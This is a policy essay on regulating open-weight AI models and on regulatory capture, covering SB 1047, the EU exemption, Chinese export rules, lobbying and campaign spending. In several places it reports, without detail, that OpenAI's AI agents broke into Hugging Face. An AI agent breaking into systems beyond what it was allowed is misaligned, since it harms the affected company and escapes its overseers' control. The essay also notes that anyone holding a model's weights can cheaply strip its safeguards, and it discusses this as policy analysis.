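A rule's wording can determine whether an open-weight developer is able to comply. California's SB 1000 calls for labels on AI-generated content that are permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove. But a user who has the weights can remove the labelling step in an afternoon, according to The Build, a programmer's blog. The requirement applies only where "technically feasible", and the blog says the text leaves unclear whether that exempts open models altogether.

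### SB 1047 and modified copies

SB 1047's shutdown duty alarmed open-weight developers more than its final wording justified. The version that legislators passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined a "full shutdown" as stopping the model's training and any copies "controlled by a developer", so copies on other people's computers did not count. In July 2026 members of Congress proposed a compulsory "kill switch" for AI models, according to CNA's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models*. They could avoid the same dispute by also limiting the requirement to copies controlled by the developer.

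SB 1047's standard for release was the harder problem for open models. A developer could not release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model, or a "derivative" of it, would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Derivatives included unmodified copies held by anyone. The developer also had to explain how its tests accounted for later modifications, such as the removal of safeguards. *Untangling AI Openness*, by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, concludes that open-weight frontier models could not have satisfied the bill. That probably goes too far, since the bill required developers to take reasonable care, not to prevent every harm. But a court might well have found it unreasonable to release a dangerous model whose safeguards anyone could remove.

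The bill divided responsibility for fine-tuned models, which someone has trained further on new data. Anyone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning and used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP became the developer of a new model. Fine-tuning that cost more than $10 million but used less computing power still produced a derivative of the original. At the chip prices used earlier, $10 million buys about 7 × 10^24 FLOP.

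Under SB 1047, people who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning a model had no duties as developers. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi reads the bill as making the original developer responsible for their copies. However, the bill's definition of a derivative mentions fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. On a literal reading, a copy stripped of its safeguards for $500 was neither a new model nor a derivative. The original developer might still have been liable for harm the copy caused, because its own model had arguably enabled that harm. A future bill should specify who is responsible for such a copy.

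### The case for open weights

**Outside scrutiny.** Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the July letter, argues that outsiders can find flaws in open models that a closed developer might miss or conceal. Some of its signatories could profit from open models, since Nvidia sells the chips and Microsoft rents out computers to run the models on. But a good example supports their argument. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the logs of the break-in by OpenAI's agents, commercial closed models refused to help on security grounds, so it used open models. Weights alone don't explain every failure, though. Nobel and colleagues point out that investigators of a self-driving car crash would also need the training data and the car's logs.

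**Competition.** According to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*, more than 200 startups wrote to the administration on 22 July 2026 that restricting foreign models could weaken startups and create a monopoly among the AI giants. Startups save money by building on models that others have paid to train. But a large company can also publish weights to draw customers to its paid cloud service, and Nobel and colleagues warn that customers may still become dependent on it.

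**Research access.** Universities can examine and adapt an open model without asking its developer. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, reports that developers had shared more than 140,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen by August 2025. Researchers who defend open models on these grounds get an expensive tool for little or nothing, and companies such as Hugging Face gain traffic by hosting the modified versions.

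**National independence.** Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued in July that open models enable sovereignty. The point is sound, because a government that has downloaded an open model can keep running it, whereas foreign customers lost access to Anthropic's Fable overnight in June. Nvidia also benefits when each country buys chips to run its own AI, and Mistral, a French developer that also signed the letter, sells itself partly as an alternative to American companies.

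In October 2026 China proposed requiring export licences for the weights of models that use at least 10^26 FLOP in training, have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten. Users outside China may therefore not get the next version of a Chinese open-weight model. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), weights already public would be exempt, and no released Chinese model was thought to have crossed the compute threshold. But four had crossed the parameter threshold, and several developers' next models probably will. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) explains that consultation on the draft ran until 15 November and that the controls would not cover access through an app or online service.

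**Liability for others' changes.** Meta told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that SB 1047 would harm open-source innovation. People had by then downloaded its Llama 3 model 20 million times, so Meta stood to bear much of any liability for misuse. Its objection is strong when a stranger spends heavily to make a harmless model dangerous, but weaker when the developer knew that a cheap modification would be enough.

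Existing law may also favour open developers more than they admit. Nobel and colleagues explain that open-source licences usually disclaim liability, and that a developer can argue it did not cause harm done with copies it no longer controlled. But publishing safety evaluations gives an injured person's lawyers evidence. Releasing a dangerous model may therefore expose a developer to less legal risk than documenting its dangers.

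**Protected speech.** Some opponents of licensing say that publishing weights is speech protected by the US Constitution. The argument goes back to the 1990s, when the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to publish his encryption code. Lawyers from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, worked on his case. An appeals panel ruled for him in 1999, although the court later withdrew the opinion. The foundation sells no AI models, but any company that does could use the same argument in court.

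An appeals court took a narrower view in 2001, in a case Nobel and colleagues cite. It upheld a federal judge's order barring a publisher from distributing software that unlocked DVDs. The court accepted that computer code was speech but allowed Congress to restrict what the code did. Weights are harder to defend as speech than Bernstein's code, since hardly anyone reads them to learn an idea. The speech objection is therefore uncertain even against a licence to publish, and much weaker against a duty to run tests.

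### What the other side answers

The main reply is that a mistaken release is permanent. AI Frontiers opposes restricting open models, but it concedes this and also that users can sometimes remove safeguards very easily.

Giving everybody the same model doesn't necessarily favour defenders either. In a post published by Anthropic on 27 July 2026, the company's Dario Amodei worries that a capable model could quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. Software is different, because a defender can sometimes repair a flaw within hours of finding it. Anthropic sells closed models, so it too has a commercial interest in this debate.

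Open models have also come close to the best closed ones. Nobel and colleagues cite an October 2025 Epoch AI estimate that open models trail by about three months on average. On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters that scored near the top of industry benchmarks, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*. That month, DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) put the gap between Chinese and American AI at just a few months.

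If the gap is three months, a dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model in January could be available for download in April. That is a reason to test open models carefully. The short gap also limits what one country can achieve alone, because a ban on American open releases would do little about a Chinese release.

### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds beyond what people could already do. Sayash Kapoor and co-authors made the idea central to the debate in 2024, when they argued that open models should be compared with closed models and with existing tools such as web search. SB 1047 contained a version of this idea, because its definition of critical harm excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find in sources other than covered models.

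The choice of baseline can decide the result. In the earlier licensing example, novices succeeded in 4% of attempts with a search engine. Suppose they succeed in 9% with the best open model already available and 11% with a new one. The new model adds two percentage points if the regulator includes the older model in the baseline, and seven if it doesn't.

Comparing a new release with earlier models makes sense for a single decision, since refusing the release would not remove those models. But if each of five releases adds two percentage points, the success rate climbs from 9% to 19% without any release looking especially dangerous. A regulator could keep the comparison and also set a ceiling on the total. The test should use a version with its safeguards removed, because a criminal would use that version.

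In August 2025, AI Frontiers argued that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages, and that AI's effect on the balance between attackers and defenders was unclear. Anthropic's Mythos and the Hugging Face break-in have since made the first claim out of date for hacking. The models involved were closed, but open models are a few months behind, so similar abilities are likely to spread. The evidence on biological weapons is less direct, because it still consists largely of inconclusive company tests.

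Companies tend to start arguing from marginal risk when they face a restriction themselves. The Next Web points out that Anthropic did so in June, when it objected that the capability that prompted the government's order was widely available from other models. The July letter made much the same argument for open weights.

### The dispute of July 2026

Kimi K3 revived an argument inside the Trump administration about Chinese open models. In 2025 officials had considered putting several Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, a trade blacklist that would have cut off American access without a licence. They also considered a security warning, supply-chain rules and an order letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach. Colleagues who wanted lighter regulation stopped all these plans, according to Axios' *The secret Trump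 administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026).

After the release, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable through distillation, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. Officials also discussed barring American cloud companies from doing business with Chinese makers of open models, according to a New York Times report cited in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

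The industry letter appeared on 24 July with about 25 signatories. Fortune (2026) describes Nvidia and Microsoft as its leaders, while the software developer Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, says Microsoft shepherded it. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, although both sell mostly closed models. The letter doesn't mention China, which made it easier to sign. According to the Times's sources, OpenAI and Anthropic had been pressing for restrictions on Chinese rivals. OpenAI could therefore support open weights in general and still want action against Moonshot.

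Anthropic did not sign, and critics accused it of trying to protect its business. Amodei replied in his post that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous abilities a public good. He wrote that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition but would not stop criminals or foreign armies from using those models.

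Amodei supports three other measures: keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, acting against large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He agrees with the signatories that open weights widen access and give customers more control, but not that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop.

The same test would be harder for an open model to pass. A closed developer could show that its servers block dangerous requests, while an open developer would have to show that the model was safe without that protection. The extra difficulty is defensible if open release really is riskier, but a rule worded identically for both could still hold back open releases. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in modules, which might eventually narrow the difference.

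The administration backed away from a broad restriction. Its August review framework left Chinese models to separate negotiations, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (2026) notes that by mid-October the administration had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. In November it instead restricted China's remote access to American chips, according to Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026). That restriction is close to Amodei's first measure and does not restrict American users of open models.

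### The European exemption

The EU's AI Act exempts open-source developers from some of its duties. Makers of general-purpose models normally have to prepare technical documentation for regulators and for businesses that build on their models. A developer can skip this if it publishes the weights and basic information about the model's design and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share the model. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

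The exemption does not cover everything that companies call open source. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer that charges for its model cannot use the exemption. Licence restrictions on commercial use can also disqualify a model, and the paper gives Llama and Mistral Large as examples of models with public weights but restrictions of this kind.

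It also excludes models above the act's threshold for systemic risk, so DeepSeek-V3 qualifies but Llama 3.1-405B does not. By October 2026, the largest Chinese models had reached about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the threshold, according to Epoch AI estimates that ChinaTalk cites. The developers of the most capable open models must therefore meet all of the act's duties. They can do most of the work before release, but little to reduce a risk that somebody discovers later.

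Qiu and colleagues use game theory to ask when an exemption like this would persuade a company to open its model. In their game, one company, the generalist, builds a general-purpose model, and another, the specialist, adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. A regulator sets how open a model must be to earn the exemption and the compliance costs or penalties for less open models. The two companies then bargain over how to split the revenue, the generalist chooses how open to make the model, and the specialist decides how much to improve it.

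Openness makes it cheaper for the specialist to adapt the model but leaves it with more of the running costs. The generalist gives up fees and gains some reputation. It will stay closed and pay the penalty if

p < θ × (δ + α₀/α₁ − ε − c) × α₁

Here p is the penalty and θ is the required openness, from 0 (unreleased) to 1 (fully open). The generalist's share of the revenue is δ, its gain in reputation is ε, and the cost of running the model is c. The model's performance is α₀ before the specialist improves it and α₁ afterwards, and revenue equals α₁.

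In one example, a generalist keeps 90% of the revenue, a specialist adds almost nothing, ε is 0.1, c is 0.05, and the required openness is 0.2. Opening the model pays only once the penalty reaches 0.35 if the model's performance is 1, or 1.75 if it is 5. The penalty must be larger for a better model because its owner gives up more in fees by opening it.

The main result is that a well-chosen rule can leave both companies better off when the model is weak, because the specialist improves it enough to increase their joint revenue. When the model is strong, the rule can at best move money from the generalist to the specialist. If the penalty is too low for the openness required, the generalist pays it and doesn't make the model more open. If the penalty and the required openness are both too high, the generalist withdraws the model.

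Qiu and colleagues left safety risks and competition between several generalists out of their model and assumed that openness is generally good, so the model can't show whether Europe set its limit in the right place. It suggests that reducing paperwork will do little to open the most profitable models, which also require the most care to release.

### Designs that could work

**Duties before release.** A law could require open-weight developers to test for dangerous abilities while they still have the only copy. Testers should try to remove the safeguards and retrain the model, as a criminal would. The law could set a budget for these attempts, such as $10,000 and two weeks, so that developers know what their model must withstand. AI Frontiers would accept third-party evaluation if the results went to a government institute and the developer explained its decision to release in writing.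 Just Security suggests making access to the American market depend on passing such tests, for both Chinese and American models.

A developer could release a model in stages, first offering it through its own servers, then giving the weights to vetted researchers, and publishing them only if neither stage revealed a serious problem. Nobel and colleagues describe similar arrangements between fully open and fully closed, such as letting auditors inspect data without publishing it.

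A trial period would delay open releases. An open developer three months behind the best closed model would be six months behind after a three-month trial, and a foreign competitor might publish first. AI Frontiers warns that keeping open models permanently behind would leave everyone dependent on a few companies. A fixed time limit would help, as would exempting models no more capable than those already available for download.

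**Liability for what the developer controls.** The developer would be liable for its tests, its statements about the model and its decision to release, but not for a dangerous ability that somebody else added at great expense. Cheap and foreseeable changes, such as removing the model's refusals, would count as part of the decision to release, because the developer could have tested for them. Nobel and colleagues suggest protecting developers who publish safety information while making it harder to escape liability for reckless releases. They also warn that small open-source projects often have neither the savings nor the insurance to survive a lawsuit, so such a law would need a size or capability threshold.

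**Controls on hosts.** A cloud company that runs an open model for customers can do much of what the original developer can't, such as checking who its customers are, watching for attacks, closing accounts and installing a corrected version. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues similarly that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. The order that officials considered in 2025 would have required too much, since no host can guarantee that a model is secure. A duty to take reasonable precautions and act on reports of abuse would be easier to meet.

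Hosts matter most for the largest models. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes, the combined memory of 35 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Few people own that much hardware, so most will rent it or use a hosting service. A small model that runs on a laptop needs no host, and a foreign government can run large ones in its own data centres.

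## Detecting and limiting regulatory capture

Anthropic and Nvidia took opposite sides in the July 2026 dispute over open weights, and both stood to gain from the policies they favoured. That is a reason to read their arguments closely, but it doesn't show that either had captured a regulator.

### Theories of capture

George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) argues that an industry usually obtains regulation for its own benefit. An industry with enough political power to win favours usually seeks limits on new competitors instead of money, because new companies would arrive to share a subsidy, while a licence that keeps them out lets the existing companies keep the whole gain. In American trucking, the number of licensed carriers fell for decades, although the freight they hauled grew immensely and more than 5,000 applications arrived each year.

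An industry can also use regulation against competing industries. Stigler found that in the early 1930s, states with shorter railway hauls, where trucks competed most with trains, tended to set lower weight limits for trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and could therefore replace the train. Something similar could happen with AI. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists schools, health care, lawyers and media companies among the groups that AI threatens and that might try to sway a central regulator.

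Another economist, Bruce Yandle, added the theory of "bootleggers and Baptists" in 1983. Baptists campaigned for bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because the bans closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the law, and the bootleggers had the money to support it.

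The R Street Institute applies this theory to AI. Lawmakers know little about a new technology, so groups with moral concerns can persuade them to focus on its possible harms, and industry lobbyists can then bend the resulting rules. The theory fits the opponents of regulation equally well. Defenders of free speech and open research oppose regulation on principle, while companies that sell chips or computing power fund the opposition. Such an alliance does not show that the Baptists on either side are wrong.

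Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a much higher standard of proof. Their definition, quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, requires that regulation repeatedly favour the industry over the public interest "by the intent and action of the industry itself". A critic therefore has to say what the public interest required and show that the rule departed from it and that the industry caused the departure. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Carpenter and Moss compare weaker claims to convicting a son of his father's murder because neighbours heard them quarrel a few days earlier.

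One of the cases in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* is the Federal Radio Commission's refusal to widen the broadcast band in 1927. Moss and Carpenter report that listeners and radio manufacturers also wanted this decision, and that there is essentially no evidence for the long-held scholarly view that established broadcasters were to blame for it because they wanted to limit competition.

Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that the public interest can be read from the laws Congress has passed. This helps when an agency is carrying out a statute, but much less with AI in the United States, where companies are mostly lobbying over what the statute should say.

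Moss and Carpenter also separate capture that raises barriers to entry from "corrosive" capture, in which companies weaken or block rules. They think corrosive capture is now considerably more common. They call capture weak if the rule still does more good than harm, and strong if it does not. Suppose a rule would bring $10 billion in benefits at a cost of $6 billion. If industry influence removes $1 billion of the benefit, the rule is still worth $3 billion and the capture is weak. If it removes $5 billion, the public loses $1 billion and the capture is strong. Repealing the rule is better than leaving it as it is only in the second case.

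### How AI companies influence policy

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in January and February 2024. They spoke to one current and one former congressional staffer; five academics and researchers; six people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation; and four experts at European and British organisations. None of those invited worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. In each 40- to 60-minute interview, the interviewer showed the expert a table of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy.

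| Channel | Interviews | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies publish voluntary safety policies that become the starting point for laws |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and trade associations |
| Influence on academics | 10 | Companies fund laboratories and supply computing power |
| Information management | 9 | OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about earlier models |
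| Status | 7 | Officials defer to executives who "build" the technology |
| Influence on the media | 7 | Sponsored articles and jointly hosted events |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Andreessen Horowitz's 2023 promise to fund like-minded candidates |

Most of the experts feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of those doubted that it was happening. One said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. Most did not think American AI policy had been captured.

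These counts show how many experts thought a channel was important, not how well it works. The table may also have prompted some answers, and the researchers chose interviewees partly through referrals. The interviews took place before any American state had passed a law on frontier models, so the experts were describing attempts at influence more than results.

Agenda-setting by AI companies is easier to see now. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, and two years later California required large developers to write and follow a plan of the same general type. A legislature might have chosen that approach on its merits, but other approaches became harder to propose once companies had defined a safety rule as a promise they write themselves.

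Dependence on company expertise has a similar effect. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies like to argue about technical details, and compared it to arguing with the military about its own statistics. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) makes the same point about lawmakers who know the limits of their knowledge and turn to the dominant companies for help. Some of this is unavoidable. Moss and Carpenter cite work by the political scientist Nolan McCarty showing that regulators who honestly pursue the public interest may still favour an industry when they need its information, and that the alternatives may be worse.

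People also move between government and industry. Cédric O, a former senior French official, co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption from the EU's AI Act that would have covered the company. A top aide to Senator Chuck Schumer became a Microsoft executive, and Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. The experts disagreed about how much such moves mattered in 2024, but several expected more of them once there were rules to interpret.

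Later research has looked for these channels in the news. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms and reports 249 instances of them in 100 news articles about AI regulation. The most common argument against regulation was that it stifles innovation.

The headline number is weaker evidence of regulatory capture than it looks, partly because the mechanisms include hyping a technology, complaining of unfair treatment and breaking existing laws, none of which has to influence a regulator. Birhane and colleagues also had two people read each article, and the two readers at first chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35, though they later resolved their differences by discussion. The results also depended on how the articles were chosen. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles that researchers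 had collected themselves, but in only 3% of the 75 from a systematic search of Reuters coverage. The 3% is probably too low, because news agencies seldom report ordinary meetings with lobbyists.

### Lobbying and election money

According to a count cited by Wei and colleagues, the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% in 2023, and industry employed 85% of them. Election spending has since become the most visible channel of influence. Federal law lets "super PACs" raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections, and two networks of them opposed each other over AI in 2026.

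Leading the Future, which began in August 2025, raised $125 million. According to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026), OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million, and another $100 million came from sources tied to a venture capital firm with a large stake in OpenAI. The network wants a single national approach to AI regulation. Common Dreams' *Watchdog's Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered* reports that the network's affiliated nonprofit has urged Congress to override state AI laws.

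The rival network, Public First, supports candidates who want stricter oversight. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* puts its fundraising at $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit in the network on condition that the money not be spent on elections, while Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million to Public First. Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reports that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state contests through two groups of its own.

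Sledge's analysis of federal records found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the congressional primaries. They spent $21.3 million of that, or 42%, on the race of one New York City candidate, Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the state legislature. Leading the Future's network tried to defeat him and Public First's tried to elect him, and he lost. By late October, only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign-finance experts attributed this to the public's growing hostility to AI.

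Voters could not easily tell what the money was for. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future's Democratic arm praised a Utah candidate for having "fought back against MAGA", while an ad for Chris Gober, a Texas Republican the network also backed, called him a "MAGA warrior".

It is hard to say what the spending achieved. A Montana Republican said he "got crushed" after a super PAC spent $877,000 on ads for his opponent. He lost by 30 points, though, and other things probably contributed. The larger effect may be on politicians who never face such a campaign. Stan (2026) writes in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that the networks backed by OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz figures aim to block state rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. A legislator who watched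 the Bores race might decide not to sponsor the next bill, and that decision would not appear in any filing. The AI companies say they are independent of these political groups.

### Do the leading laboratories want to shut out rivals?

Critics who accuse AI laboratories of asking for rules to keep out competitors are applying Stigler's theory to AI. OpenAI gave this accusation some support in 2023, when Sam Altman asked Congress to license the most capable models. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators.

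In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 so that developers would have to monitor their models during training and testing, and to strengthen the law's security rules. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI had just added such safeguards itself, at what it called "great cost". Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the change could create a "moat" around established developers, though he added that the protections might also be necessary. A year earlier, OpenAI had made much the same argument to Governor Newsom, warning that large firms could absorb compliance costs that young companies often could not.

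OpenAI's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) went further on 9 September, calling on Congress to pass mandatory national rules before it adjourned. A week later Vice President JD Vance attacked companies that say they have "built Frankenstein" and then ask the government to regulate it. He mainly argued that they should stop, or give other businesses the tools to defend themselves. The Townhall columnist who quotes him goes further, arguing that regulation would crush open-source competitors.

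The companies' earlier conduct does not fit the accusation well. OpenAI and Meta both opposed SB 1047. *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules* (Meyer, 2025) reports that OpenAI asked the Trump administration in March 2025 to protect it from state AI bills. OpenAI also lobbied against SB 53 that year, although Lehane now lists that law among those the company has supported. *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Altman planned to argue in Washington in June 2026 against requiring government approval before a release. This reversed his 2023 position. Critics had called OpenAI's policy ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism" that April, according to the headline of *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026).

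OpenAI's record up to the summer of 2026 therefore looks more like an effort to avoid rules than to use them to keep out competitors. Anthropic has backed stricter rules more consistently. But its June proposal to let the government block releases would apply mainly to companies as rich as itself. Within days of that proposal, the government used a similar power against Anthropic's own models.

Both companies reply that the rules they support exempt small developers. Lehane wants requirements only for "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier. He also argues that public standards would reduce the concentration of power, because the laboratories now largely set their own rules. In a 2025 reply to Sacks, Amodei pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue and that startups are among Anthropic's most important customers.

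An exemption works well for startups. It does less for a challenger that has just outgrown it and faces the full fixed costs, or for an open-weight developer that cannot monitor users. Lehane's wording also leaves unclear whether the rules would cover a 40-person company with a frontier model. He asks for rules based on capability, which would include the company, but also for rules that apply only to well-resourced laboratories, which would exclude it.

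A large company might want binding rules for other reasons. OpenAI would prefer AI to be regulated only at the federal level, so a national law could relieve it of several state ones. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, as was Anthropic, according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026), and investors dislike legal uncertainty. OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face, which may have changed some minds. Lehane writes that OpenAI reconsidered some bills because of the recent jump in capabilities. Outsiders cannot use the company's public statements to tell these motives apart.

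There is at least as much evidence of companies weakening rules. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees described attempts to widen the AI Act's open-source exemption and raise its compute thresholds. After the overnight lobbying against the White House's draft order in May 2026, the final version gave the government 30 days with new models instead of 90. The September accord left companies to hire their own auditors, and AP reports that Trump has encouraged "self-policing". Even this evidence does not fully meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for showing capture, because Trump already opposed anything that might slow the industry and might have weakened the order without the lobbying.

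### A test for a single clause

Proving capture can take years of records, but legislators have to vote on a draft much sooner. Five questions help them judge each clause separately, since one bill may contain both good and self-serving provisions. The questions apply to deleted clauses as well as new ones.

The table includes questions for them about OpenAI's proposal to add monitoring to SB 53 and the campaign for a federal override of state AI laws.

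| Question | Monitoring during development | Federal override of state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked for it? | OpenAI, in public | Leading the Future's nonprofit, trade groups and the White House |
| Who is exempt? | Companies below SB 53's revenue line, if the line stays | Every developer, from the state rules that Congress overrides |
| Whose costs rise? | Large developers that don't yet monitor; OpenAI has already paid for much of it | Nobody's in the industry, unless Congress adds federal duties |
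| Who wrote the standard? | Nobody yet; OpenAI hopes its own reporting framework will inform federal policy | Congress, if there is one |
| Does the public case stand without the sponsor? | Yes: the Hugging Face break-in happened before release, when most disclosure duties had not begun | Only if a federal rule replaces what the states lose |

The last question matters most. The break-in would be a reason to require monitoring even if OpenAI had opposed the duty, so the legislature should keep the clause and deal with the suspicious answers separately. It could let companies meet the duty by any method that detects a stated kind of incident, have someone other than OpenAI write the technical standard, and give companies a year to comply after they cross the revenue threshold.

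A federal override of state AI laws raises a greater concern about capture than the state laws do. The cost of complying with conflicting state rules is a fair objection to laws on hiring software or chatbots, but the state laws on frontier models already exempt small developers. If Congress overrode the frontier laws without replacing them, the savings would go to the largest companies.

A clause that does badly on the first four questions may still be worth passing, just as the radio commission's decision suited listeners as well as broadcasters. The questions are a more reliable guide to what needs rewriting than to anyone's motives.

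### Safeguards

The first question is hard to answer unless governments publish their contacts with companies. Because the European Commission registers its senior members' meetings, campaigners could calculate that 77% of those about AI in 2023 were with industry. Most of the experts in Wei and colleagues' study doubted that transparency would be enough, and one thought disclosing lobbyists' meetings would help only slightly. Publishing the wording each visitor asked for would be more useful than a list of names and dates, because anyone could compare it with the final text. Officials should also publish their reasons, since the Cato Institute argues that unexplained federal decisions about individual models invite cronyism.

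Governments also need technical staff who can check what companies tell them. Wei and colleagues recommend full funding for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that develops technical standards, and more public computing power for researchers. Companies already help to fund some technical posts in government. One former staffer thought that adding technical expertise to congressional offices made the most extreme regulation less likely. That could mean better rules or offices more sympathetic to industry, and the experts' advice is easier to trust when the public pays their salaries.

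A cooling-off period bars officials from working for the industry, or from lobbying their old colleagues, for some time after they leave. But few people understand frontier AI, and a strict ban could discourage them from joining the government. A narrower rule would let a former official do technical work at a laboratory immediately but forbid contact with the old office for two years. To enforce this rule, ethics officials would have to understand the jobs well enough, and one expert told Wei and colleagues that they often don't.

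Illinois requires auditors to be financially independent of the developer but still lets the developer choose them. Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer and expects to keep it as a client for four more years. If a harsh report raises the chance that the developer leaves by 50 percentage points, the report costs the auditor $4 million on average. If an unduly lenient report has a 10% chance of being discovered, the penalty for it would have to exceed $40 million to outweigh that loss. When a regulator assigns the auditor, the developer can no longer punish a harsh report by leaving.

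Brundage and colleagues recommend measures short of compulsory assignment of auditors. These include standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and cooling-off periods for people moving between auditors and companies in either direction. They also say it is urgent to find ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. They would create an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees American accounting firms, with power to withdraw accreditation. Compulsory assignment has its own risks, because a captured regulator could assign lenient auditors to every company, and it may have few experts to choose from.

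Private regulators can also be captured. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), which proposed that governments license private bodies to regulate AI companies, concedes that bodies selling their services to those companies might help them cheat. Under this proposal, a government could oversee five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies, but it would still need a well-funded office to do so. OpenAI has endorsed two related California bills, SB 813 on designating independent assessors and AB 1405 on auditors' independence. Its support is no reason to reject them, but legislators should check who would write the qualifications for assessors and auditors.

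The money for this work should come from a source that no single company can cut off. A levy set by law would work if every covered developer had to pay it and the proceeds went to the regulator or a common audit fund. A company that disliked a report could not withhold its share, even if it paid 40% of the total. Voluntary grants and research that depends on a company's donated computing power lack this protection.

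Most of these measures guard against improper influence on government decisions, but companies often gain more when a government doesn't act. Moss and Carpenter's book includes a proposal to have the White House office that reviews federal regulations also examine agencies' failures to act. It also suggests that agencies appoint internal "devil's advocates" to argue against the prevailing view. An AI regulator could be required to publish its reasons within 90 days whenever it receives a serious incident report and decides to do nothing.

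## Planning for a rule to be revised or repealed

Requiring an agency to explain why it hasn't acted does little good if the rule it enforces is wrong. Legislators can write laws that include ways to correct their own rules. These provisions can also justify acting earlier, because a rule that is easy to undo needs less evidence behind it.

### Tools for correction

A sunset clause guards against a bad or outdated rule surviving because nobody gets round to repealing it. Obernolte and Trahan's draft, for example, would end its duties on frontier developers after three years unless Congress renewed them. But an expiry date also means that a rule's supporters, rather than its opponents, have to win the next vote. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can block either the repeal of a permanent rule or the renewal of an expiring one. A useful rule could therefore lapse even though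 most of Congress wanted to keep it.

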